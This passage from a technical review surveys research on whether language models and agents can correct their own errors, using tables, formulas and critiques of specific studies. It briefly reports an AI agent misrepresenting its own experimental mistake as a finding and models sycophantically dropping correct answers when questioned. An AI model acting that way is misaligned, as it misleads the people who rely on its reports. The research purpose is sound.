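Some comparisons also made correction look better than it was by giving it more computation than the baseline. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers, then answer again. With three copies and two rounds of debate, GPT-3.5 produced nine responses to each GSM8K problem and scored 83.0%, against 76.7% for a single response. But a majority vote over nine independent responses, a method called self-consistency, scored 88.2%. The original debate paper had compared its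 method with a vote over only three responses, which Huang and colleagues measured at 82.5%. They concluded that debate works as a fairly computation-heavy form of voting, in which the models tally the answers themselves.

Finally, some first answers were bad because the first prompt was unclear. One *Self-Refine* task was to write a text that included every word from a list of 20 to 30. The first prompt didn't clearly state this requirement, but in the feedback step the model was told to look for missing words. When Huang and colleagues reran the task, correction raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they changed the first prompt to ask for "ALL" of the words, the first draft alone included 81.8%, and running *Self-Refine* on it reduced this to 75.1%.

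Kamoi and colleagues later found the same weakness in other studies. *Constitutional AI* did not instruct the model to avoid harm when it wrote its first responses, although it could have. For some tasks, *Self-Refine* even used wrongly labeled examples in the first prompt and correctly labeled ones in the correction prompt. After surveying work up to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown a model improving its own answers from its own prompted feedback on general tasks under fair conditions. Fine-tuning on large amounts of feedback data did work, and later methods such as SCoRe use reinforcement learning to train models to revise their answers.

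In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues also criticize studies that report negative results. They argue that researchers should test self-correction with the best available correction prompts before reporting that it fails, and they point out that most studies, including that of Huang and colleagues, used simple ones. The 2023 evidence is therefore strong against the methods in use at the time, but weaker against intrinsic self-correction in general.

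### Why review fails

A reviewer has to find an error and then fix it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models can correct errors when told where they are, but struggle to find them. Its dataset contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 model, with the first logical error, if any, marked in each. The tasks were simple and unambiguous, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap, and annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the errors were. The best model, GPT-4, correctly located the error or said there was none in only 52.87% of cases.

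When a model checked each step separately, it more often reported a mistake in a solution that had none. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each additional check gives the model another chance to report a mistake, which is a reason to be careful with prompts that ask for a thorough review.

The researchers tested whether PaLM 2 could correct a solution when told where the error was but not what was wrong. The model kept all the steps before the error, resampled the faulty step until it got a different one (up to eight tries), and then completed the solution. As a control, the researchers repeated this from randomly chosen locations. The first two columns of numbers below are shares of the solutions with a wrong final answer, and the last two are shares of those with a right one.

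| Task | Fixed, true location | Fixed, random location | Spoiled, true location | Spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

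Knowing the error's location raised the number of repairs by at least 70% on every task, but the model still failed to fix more than half of the wrong solutions. "Can correct" therefore somewhat overstates the result, though finding the error was clearly a bigger obstacle than fixing it. In simulations, repairs outweighed damage on most tasks once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time, an accuracy GPT-4 didn't reach. The overall result also depends on how many answers were right to begin with.

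Models also abandon answers when someone merely questions them. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models' answers to classification questions without offering any evidence. Over 67,640 short conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell by 35.1 points for Claude 1.3, 6.4 for GPT-4 and 5.5 for PaLM 2 Bison.

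The wording of the challenge mattered a great deal. "Are you sure?" lowered scores by 8.1 points and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 22.9, although neither contains any information about the question. Part of this effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, and a model that reviews its work in private has no user to agree with. But the 2023 review prompt also implied that the answer was faulty, and GPT-3.5 seems to have responded to it much as models respond to these challenges.

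However, every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, so a change was some evidence that the original answer was wrong. Its accuracy still fell because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones. At first, 88.4% of its answers were right, and changing 10.4% of those lowered accuracy by about 9.2 points. Correcting every wrong answer it changed would have added back only 3.5 points.

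A model may also miss a fault because it favours its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports tests by the research group Epoch AI in which none of six current models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round of the same tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, without noticing its own mistake.

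Self-preference helps explain why some errors survive a review, but it cannot explain the accuracy losses of 2023, which came from models discarding right answers. The same model can abandon an answer too readily under one prompt and favor it too strongly under another. In both cases, its verdict depends too little on whether the answer is right.

### Where checking is easier than solving

Some tasks avoid most of these difficulties because their answers are easier to check than to produce. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of naming politicians born in New York. A model can check its list by asking a separate question about each name, and each question is easier than producing the list. Chain-of-Verification uses this approach. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. Finding a solution may take many attempts, but checking one takes a line of arithmetic.

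*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case, SAT problems, where a solution can be very hard to find but anyone can check one. The model was given a logical formula made up of many clauses, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false", and had to find values that satisfy all of them. In the second step, it received its own solution and an instruction to check the clauses one at a time.

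| Model | First answer | After review | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

The models made these large gains without outside evidence, and they made hardly any correct solutions wrong. A clause is either satisfied or not, which leaves little room for vague doubts about an answer.

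Stav and colleagues then looked at 23 types of question from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Two language models rated how easy each type was to verify, and these ratings correlated with the average gain from review (a rank correlation of 0.65). The gain also correlated with how much reasoning a question needed (0.54). Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16.2 points, while film recommendations, which involve little reasoning and have no clear test of correctness, lost 4.3. These correlations are only modest evidence, because they cover just 23 question types and rely on ratings from other models, but they agree with the SAT results.

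The word game Codenames shows what can happen when a model has no such test. One player gives a one-word clue, and a partner has to guess several target words from it. After reviewing its clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3 Pro replaced 38.4% and improved from 1.89 to 2.07. A model that replaces nearly every answer isn't using the review to separate good answers from bad ones. Developers can measure the replacement rate without knowing any correct answers, so a very high rate is a convenient warning sign.

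The agent that made the mistake with the cancelled order is relatively well placed to catch it if the order table is still in its prompt, because status and date are explicit conditions it can check. If the prompt contains only its reply of $2,126.32, it has no evidence of the mistake. Similarly, a model that misread a screenshot has no evidence of its error if it reviews only its own notes.

### Correction within one chain of reasoning

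In all these experiments the model finishes an answer before reviewing it, but a model can also notice a mistake halfway through and change course. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by planting errors. A model wrote the first 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) of a solution to a maths problem. Another model then introduced a mistake, for instance by moving a decimal point or turning a multiplication into a division. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it, with no prompt to check anything.

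In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 calculated an overtime rate of $15, then wrote that the multiplier in the problem was 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

Models varied widely in how often they recovered from a planted error. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, solved 96.4% of the problems normally and 89.3% with a planted error. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the three smallest models fell from about 90% to between 9% and 12%. QwQ, another reasoning model, solved 66.4% when it had written the opening itself and 24.0% when a different model had written it. Silver and colleagues noticed that an unfamiliar style often kept QwQ from starting its usual self-questioning, so its ability to correct errors seems to depend on a particular way of writing.

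The planted errors were probably easier to catch than natural ones. Many directly contradicted the problem, which was still in the prompt, and the model would have been unlikely to write them itself. A model's own mistakes are ones it rated as plausible when it generated them. Silver and colleagues also changed only details of a calculation, not the plan, and fixing a bad plan may require the model to discard most of its work. Still, the results show that correction without outside evidence is possible, to some degree even in models without special training for it.

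A model like R1 may reconsider a step several times before it gives its "first" answer, which changes what a later review can achieve. The obvious slips are already gone by then, and the remaining errors are those the model has already failed to notice.

### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven test sets. The table shows average accuracy across several models for the intrinsic methods and two single-call baselines. MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

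| Method | GSM8K | MATH | CommonSenseQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 86.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 18.6% |
| Single answer, with a prompt to reason step by step | 92.0% | 72.6% | 78.0% | 16.5% |
| RCI | 87.0% | 74.9% | 76.3% | 20.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 92.2% | 79.3% | 78.5% | 37.4% |
| *Self-Refine* | 91.7% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 40.7% |
| Reflexion without tools | 67.6% | 65.0% | 63.9% | 19.3% |

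These results only partly contradict the findings of 2023. *Self-Refine* beats a single answer everywhere, and with Chain-of-Verification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers on three hard test sets while making only 7.5% of its right answers wrong. But RCI, the method whose prompts Huang and colleagues had mostly used, still barely helped with maths and lowered accuracy on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8K, simply asking the model to reason step by step worked as well as *Self-Refine*.

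The biggest gains are also the least trustworthy evidence of self-correction, because they start from suspiciously low baselines. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, well above the baseline of 18.6%. Something in the first prompt or the scoring must have lowered the models' scores, and almost any second attempt could have fixed it. The baseline for QwQ on GSM8K is similarly odd. Tie and colleagues report 63.4%, while Silver and colleagues measured 95.2% with a preview version of the model.

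Tie and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model because its training drew on R1. It started from much higher scores, and intrinsic correction took more time but hardly changed them, with slight gains on some test sets and slight losses on others. Tie and colleagues attribute the small effect to the checking that the model already does in its first answer. A high baseline also leaves less to improve, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

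The newer results from Stav and colleagues fit this picture. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open-ended questions of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a small but statistically significant gain. Its improvement from 84.0% to 85.1% on the multiple-choice questions could be chance. High starting scores can't fully explain why the gains were so small, because Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 34.2% to 35.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. It changed many answers, but the percentages work out to 17 wrong answers corrected and 15 right answers made wrong, out of 161. The model could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones on these questions, which were at the edge of its knowledge.

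### Which conclusions of 2023 still hold

Reviewing its own answer no longer makes a model's reasoning worse as a general rule, contrary to the most quoted result. None of the four comparisons with Gemini Pro on SAT, BIG-Bench Extra Hard and Humanity's Last Exam showed a loss, and even much weaker models made large gains on SAT. For strong reasoning models, self-review now usually changes scores by at most a point or two, unless the task has explicit conditions to check.

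Huang and colleagues' explanation has held up better. They argued that models fail to correct themselves because they cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. This is still true for hard questions with no easy check, and most of the exceptions are tasks where judging an answer is easy.

Their call for a fair comparison of computation also remains valid, and the newer studies do not provide one. Stav and colleagues compared one call to the model with two or three, and Tie and colleagues used only the single-call baselines above. Neither study shows that a review is a better use of the extra calls than a majority vote. Voting isn't possible for some tasks, however, such as writing an essay, where each response is different.

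Weak first prompts also remain a problem. Stav and colleagues checked that their review prompts added no new information about the task. But for the open-ended questions of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt describes the model as "a precise short-answer engine" and asks for an exact string or number, while the revision prompt also asks for reasoning. The four weaker models gained between 3 and 12 points on these questions. Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons before answering with either prompt, gained 1.4. Some of the larger gains may come from letting a model reason before it answers.

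Huang and colleagues recommended using external feedback wherever it is available, and nothing since then has weakened that advice.

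## The arithmetic of help and harm

A critic that interrupts an agent can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. Its effect on the success rate depends on what share of failing runs it rescues, what share of succeeding runs it ruins, and how many runs of each kind there are. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), the study of interrupted agents mentioned earlier, turns this into a test that developers can run before they switch a critic on.

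### The break-even failure rate

Run an agent on the same tasks twice, once without correction and once with it. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without correction. The recovery rate r is the share of these failures that succeed with correction, and the disruption rate d is the share of the original successes that fail with it. Recoveries then make up p·r of all tasks and disruptions (1 − p)·d, so the success rate changes by

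p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r > d − p·d. Adding p·d to both sides and dividing by r + d gives the condition for correction to help:

p > d/(r + d).

If the two rates are equal, for example, the agent must fail on more than half of its tasks before correction is worthwhile.

Vasudev and colleagues tried this in a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores. The agent ran on Qwen-3-8B, a small open language model, and the estimates were p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The break-even rate is 0.56/0.68, or 0.82, which is below 0.89, so the critic should help. The predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 points.

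The pilot's measured gain was 4.7 points. This agreement doesn't confirm anything, because r and d came from the same runs and the difference is only rounding. The percentages are consistent with 150 runs, of which 16 succeeded without the critic. The critic disrupted 9 of those successes and recovered 16 of the 134 failures. Because d is estimated from only 16 runs, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.33 to 0.77.

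In the full experiment on 202 tasks, the agent succeeded only 5.8% of the time without the critic. At the pilot's rates, the critic should have raised this by about 8 percentage points, but the best intervention raised it by only 2.8.

The condition becomes much harder to meet as agents improve. Reitich (2026) independently derives the same formula in *Correction and Corruption* and calculates the break-even ratio of r to d, which is 3 for a system that succeeds 75% of the time and 19 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. At 95%, even a critic that recovered every failure would do net harm if it disrupted more than one in 19 successes. Upgrading the agent while keeping the same critic may therefore turn a gain into a loss, even if r and d stay the same.

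Published accuracies often don't reveal how frequently a model corrects wrong answers or spoils right ones. In the 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 correct answers out of 200 after it reviewed its work. Reitich points out that the model may have corrected anywhere from none to all 9 of its wrong answers, while spoiling between 8 and 17 right ones. Determining the actual numbers requires a record of each answer before and after revision.

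### An accurate critic that lowered success

For their main experiment, Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic with 0.6 billion parameters on 7,636 steps from agents' runs on HotPotQA and GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that require web browsing and other tools. Each step carried the label of its whole run, success or failure. On held-out tasks the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a critic gives a randomly chosen step from a failed run a higher failure score than one from a successful run, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a plot of true alarms against false alarms at every possible threshold.)

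The critic intervened when it estimated the probability of failure at above 0.6, at most three times in a run of up to 15 actions. One intervention, rollback, undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. The other kept the action and appended a warning that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure". The researchers tested each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, rescaled to reduce overconfidence. The table shows the best and worst of the four variants, with success rates in percent and changes in percentage points.

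| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, 100 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 (−2.3) | 49.7 (−7.3) |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 (0.0) | 66.7 (−3.6) |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 (−25.5) | 34.7 (−29.3) |
| GAIA, 30 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 (−4.4) | 8.9 (−10.0) |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 (−3.3) | 23.3 (−11.1) |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 (−30.0) | 12.2 (−34.5) |
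| ALFWorld, 202 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 (+2.8) | 6.9 (+1.1) |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 (+1.1) | 13.4 (−1.3) |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 (+0.5) | 15.3 (−0.8) |

No variant beat the agent alone on HotPotQA or GAIA. The critic's accuracy doesn't explain the differences between agents very well. Its AUROC was highest for Qwen (0.98), but Qwen lost more on HotPotQA than GLM (0.97). Its AUROC was lowest for MiniMax (0.90), which is still good, yet MiniMax lost a quarter of its tasks or more.

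A critic can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms, because AUROC measures only the ranking of scores, not performance at a particular threshold. In one round of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen solved 58 without the critic. With uncalibrated rollback, the critic intervened at least three times in 78 tasks. Even if these included all 42 tasks that Qwen had failed, the critic must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 that Qwen could solve alone. The phrase "accurate failure prediction" in the paper's subtitle therefore overstates the critic's accuracy in use.

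Interrupting the agent at random was only slightly worse than letting the critic choose when to intervene. Vasudev and colleagues rolled the agent back at random steps on HotPotQA, about as often as the critic had, and Qwen's success rate fell from 57.0% to 49.0%. With the critic, the success rate was 51.0% in that comparison and 54.7% in the main experiment. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more, so the critic's timing may have been somewhat better than chance, but most of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all. Random rollbacks at half of all steps lowered success to 41.7%.

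### How early interruptions do harm

On HotPotQA, the agent alone would have finished every disrupted run correctly at step 0 or 1, the first two steps. Qwen often had the correct answer immediately. For example, when asked which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2", it had the right name, Laurie Metcalf, at step 0. The critic intervened, so the agent started a search, which triggered another intervention. The agent kept searching until it ran out of steps and never submitted an answer.

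The share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, a larger increase than the drop in its success rate. Submitting the agent's last proposed answer when the steps ran out might have avoided much of that drop. Calibration barely reduced interventions for MiniMax, from 2.78 to 2.71 per task, but cut them from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend forbidding interventions before step 2, which they estimate would recover 2 to 3 points. On ALFWorld, though, intervening only late in the run removed the benefit. Qwen's success rate was 4.3% with late-only rollback, compared with 5.8% on its own, and late-only warnings made no difference. Early interruptions do the most harm when the agent already has the answer, but in a long household task they may be the only ones that come in time to help.

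An agent can also make an error and still be on course to succeed. *When to Intervene?* examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces of web and computer-use agents, and the agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help. The share ranged from 33% for a GPT-5 web agent to 66% for one of the desktop agents. A judge that correctly flagged every error could therefore still interrupt many runs that needed no help. False alarms cause a related problem when web agents retry finished tasks, as a later section describes.

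### What perfect timing would have gained

If an oracle allowed the interventions only on runs that would otherwise fail, d would be zero and the gain would be p·r. Vasudev and colleagues calculated this ceiling for calibrated rollback on HotPotQA. Combined with the actual results, the ceiling gives both rates for each agent. The last column is for oracle best-of-two selection, in which the agent runs twice without a critic and the oracle picks the better run.

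| Agent | p | r | d | Break-even p | Oracle intervention | Oracle best of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.49 | +7.7 points | +11.0 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.36 | +4.7 points | +6.7 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.81 | +4.0 points | +11.0 points |

All three agents failed less often than their break-even rates. MiniMax recovered somewhat less often than the others, but its far higher disruption rate accounts for nearly all of its loss.

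In the best-of-two column, Qwen gains 11 points, which means that a second run solved about a quarter of the tasks that the first had failed, whereas rollback recovered 18%. For all three agents, running again would have recovered more failures than the critic did. This requires a complete second run and, without an oracle, a judge to choose between the two runs. A later section covers the theory of such selection.

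Luck also affects r and d. Any intervention changes the rest of the run, so some failures become successes and some successes become failures, however good or bad the critic is. If interventions only reshuffled the outcomes, recoveries and disruptions would be equally common, so p·r would equal (1 − p)·d and the break-even rate would equal p. Qwen's two figures, 0.43 and 0.49, are fairly close, but MiniMax's are much too far apart to be due to luck.

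### How far the negative result reaches

The losses on HotPotQA are well supported for MiniMax and plausible for Qwen. With only 30 GAIA tasks, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more, which includes MiniMax's collapse but not the smaller losses of the best variants for the other two agents. The ALFWorld gain of 2.8 points is about 17 extra successes in 606 runs. Its p-value is 0.014, but Vasudev and colleagues tried four variants. If that figure is uncorrected, as the paper's conventions suggest, correcting for multiple tests would raise it to 0.056. They treat the gain as directional evidence.

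The interventions were also crude. The critic had learned only to predict the outcome of the run, so its warning that an action may lead to failure couldn't identify what was wrong. Undoing the latest click won't help if the agent made its mistake three steps earlier. The researchers also tried a more specific message from the agent's own model. With it, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% with the standard warning to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% without a critic. MiniMax's success rate fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%. HiViG, a richer intervention covered in the next section, did better.

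Larger critics with 14 billion parameters were no more accurate than the small one, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.93. The researchers blame the lack of varied training data, which is reasonable, but it means they didn't test a really capable critic. The oracle ceiling doesn't fill this gap, because it assumes perfect knowledge of which runs will fail but keeps the same crude interventions. It therefore sets an upper limit on the gains from better timing, but not on the gains from better advice.

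### What the two rates depend on

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent matters more than the critic. Splitting each rate in two shows where either could matter:

r = (share of failures flagged) × (share of flagged failures repaired)

d = (share of successes flagged) × (share of flagged successes spoiled)

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) and *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) both use this decomposition. The first factor in each line depends on the judge and its threshold, and a higher AUROC allows a better trade-off between detection and false alarms. The second factor depends on the agent and the content of the feedback. A critic with perfect detection is useless if the agent can't repair anything, and frequent false alarms are harmless if the agent ignores them.

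Xie and colleagues' coding critic is evidence that the critic can matter a great deal. With the same model writing the code, reinforcement learning raised the critic's recovery rate from 3.8% to 5.1% and cut its disruption rate from 38% to 11%. The break-even failure rate therefore fell from 0.91, just below the model's actual failure rate of 0.92, to 0.68.

Additional information can also raise d. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and the revision broke 28. When the prompt also contained material on the task from another model, Mistral, the revision broke 100. In a separate experiment, each model answered 500 arithmetic problems again after receiving the other's worked solutions. Mistral's solutions lowered Llama's accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%, while Llama's raised Mistral's from 34.6% to 85.2%. A rate measured for one pairing is evidently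 a poor predictor of the rate for another.

The rates also don't transfer reliably to a different mix of tasks. In Reitich's arithmetic experiments, predictions from overall rates had an average error of 0.8 points when the mix stayed the same. When all the problems came from a single difficulty level, the error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. Rates measured in a pilot on easy web tasks may therefore predict results on hard ones poorly.

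Some apparent recoveries have nothing to do with better answers. Chen and colleagues studied models that reviewed their own work and separated changes in the answer from changes in whether a program could read the answer at all. A first response may run out of space before stating its result, for instance, and the "correction" then merely supplies it. The change in accuracy divides exactly into three parts:

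total change = change among answers readable both times + gain from newly readable answers − loss from answers no longer readable.

In 12 combinations of model and task where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the last two terms together outweighed the first. Changing the prompts could turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain on the same task. Forcing a readable answer from the reasoning the models had already written removed a median of 71% of the excess effect. Most of these models had 12 billion parameters or fewer. A check with less data on two much larger models found total gains of up to 27.5 points but no net change in the readable answers. Developers who estimate r and d should therefore count unreadable and missing answers separately.

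### Repeated rounds

Many loops revise an answer several times. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, treat every answer as either correct or incorrect and assume that its chance of changing depends only on its current state. Mathematicians call this a two-state Markov model. The "error correction rate" is r for a single round and the "error introduction rate" is d. Liu and Meng's rule is to continue only if

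r/d > accuracy/(1 − accuracy).

Since accuracy is 1 − p, the right side is (1 − p)/p. Multiplying both sides by p·d gives p·r > (1 − p)·d, the same inequality as before.

The model also predicts where repeated revision ends up. Let aₖ be the accuracy after k rounds. Correct answers survive with probability 1 − d and wrong ones become correct with probability r, so

aₖ₊₁ = (1 − d)·aₖ + r·(1 − aₖ).

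Accuracy stops changing when losses equal gains, d·a = r·(1 − a), which gives the limit a* = r/(r + d). Subtracting a* from both sides of the equation shows how accuracy approaches it:

aₖ − a* = (1 − r − d)ᵏ · (a₀ − a*).

With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, accuracy approaches 75%, and the distance to that limit shrinks by 40% each round. A system that starts at 50% rises to 60%, 66% and then 69.6%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84%, 80.4% and then 78.2%. The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy, so correction helps only a system that starts below the limit. The limit equals 1 minus the break-even failure rate.

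Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit earlier and tested it over five rounds with eight models on eight datasets. Rates estimated from a single round predicted the later accuracies well. When they set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged to the same level each time. But their procedure suited the theory's assumptions, because each round asked the question again and gave the language model only its latest answer, so no history could build up. *Self-Refine*, by contrast, keeps every earlier draft and critique in the prompt.

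Even with a fixed procedure, r can fall because the easy errors are corrected first. Suppose half of the wrong answers have a 40% chance of correction each round and the other half have none. The overall recovery rate is 20% in the first round. After that round, 60% of the correctable answers and all of the others are still wrong, so the rate falls to 15% in the second. *KOR-Bench* (2024), a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, found most corrections in the first two of five rounds. That fits a falling r, although constant rates would also produce smaller gains each round.

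The disruption rate can rise for a similar reason. In a loop that stops when the judge approves, a correct answer stays in the loop only if the judge has wrongly rejected it, and a judge that has made this mistake once may well repeat it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became worse over successive rounds at recognising the correct answers still in the loop. *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, an earlier version of Liu and Meng's paper, accordingly defines both rates separately for each round.

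The model also assumes that how an answer became correct doesn't matter. Reitich tested this with two different operations, a worked solution from another model followed by a check by a third. The rates predicted by multiplying the separately measured transition rates differed from the directly measured ones by 2 to 6 percentage points on average, but for some groups of tasks the largest error was about 13 points. That is accurate enough for a rough forecast of two steps, but not necessarily for an agent that takes 50.

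In Liu and Meng's experiments with seven models on maths and general reasoning questions, repeated self-correction raised accuracy for only two, o3-mini by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6. It left o4-mini unchanged, and GPT-5 was among those that got worse. The models that avoided a loss had a disruption rate below 0.5%, which is close to the limit the formula sets for an accurate model. At 95% accuracy, the disruption rate has to be less than a nineteenth of the recovery rate, so a recovery rate of 10% allows a disruption rate of just over 0.5%.

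Liu and Meng then changed the prompt so that GPT-4o-mini had to verify its answer before revising it. The disruption rate dropped from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. Since a 2% rate can lower the score by at most two points per round, the original loss must have accumulated over several rounds. The gain was small because the model still corrected very few errors.

### Where recoveries come from

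A system without new evidence can recover from an error only if it recognises the error and can produce something better. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability as the generation–verification gap. Let f be the model that generates answers and g the one that verifies them. For a task x, f produces answer y with probability f(y | x), and g gives it a score û(x, y). A weighting function w turns the scores into weights, which define a new distribution of answers:

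f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û(x, y)).

If J is the average quality of answers, here the share that are correct, then

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f).

In the simplest case, w is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap more simply as the accuracy of an answer selected from several minus the accuracy of a single answer. Under that definition, a majority vote can produce a positive gap without any model examining the answers.

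Suppose the web agent reports the right cost of the cancelled order in half of its runs, and a judge accepts 90% of the right reports and 30% of the wrong ones. Of 100 reports, the judge accepts 45 right and 15 wrong. Accuracy among those is 75%, a gap of 25 points. If the agent instead redoes each rejected report once, with the same even chance of success, overall accuracy rises to 65%. In general, for a task with success probability a, one redo changes accuracy by

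a·(1 − a)·(t − u),

where t is the share of right answers accepted and u the share of wrong ones. The gain disappears if the judge can't tell right from wrong, and also if the agent never succeeds. This treats a redo as just another draw from the same distribution, without the help of any feedback.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from various open models and had models score them. On maths problems, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models, which could solve some problems but couldn't usefully judge their own solutions. The gap grew with a stronger verifier when the generator was fixed, and shrank with a stronger generator when the verifier was fixed. A stronger generator leaves less room for improvement, and its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. To account for the reduced room for improvement, they also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on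 each question by the distance to a perfect score. With some scoring methods, this relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model.

Task type mattered as much as model size. On factual questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering by its own verdicts changed this by less than a point. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question usually can't recognise the right answer either. On small sudoku puzzles the same model solved 8.8%, and filtering added 17.0 points. Smaller models gained almost nothing there, even though a sudoku solution is easy to check in principle. These were 2024 models without training as assistants, and the newer models that Stav and colleagues tested on SAT problems made much better use of easy checks. The result for factual questions probably depends less on model generation, because it comes from missing knowledge.

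The gap also shrinks when a model is trained on answers it has accepted. Song and colleagues repeated this training and found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The trained models produced less varied answers, and rare correct answers became rarer, so the verifier had fewer of them to select.

When a model lacks a fact, the feedback has to supply it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* uses its version of the formula to explain why. If a checker only flags a wrong claim about an obscure compound, the model has almost no chance of correcting it on a retry, so better detection doesn't improve accuracy. The paper's method therefore puts the correct reference value into the prompt before the model rewrites the claim.

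## Checking an action before it is carried out

A web agent that opens the wrong order wastes a step or two, but cancelling the wrong order may do damage that no later critique can repair. A critic that reviews each action before it runs can prevent such damage, although it has to judge the action without seeing the result.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, divide what a web agent can change into temporary state, such as an open menu, and persistent state, such as data on the server. They call an action destructive if it changes persistent state. Their system, WebOperator, searches a site by trying one route, backing up and trying another. If the agent cancels an order along the way, returning to the order page won't restore the order, and the system's record of that page will be wrong.

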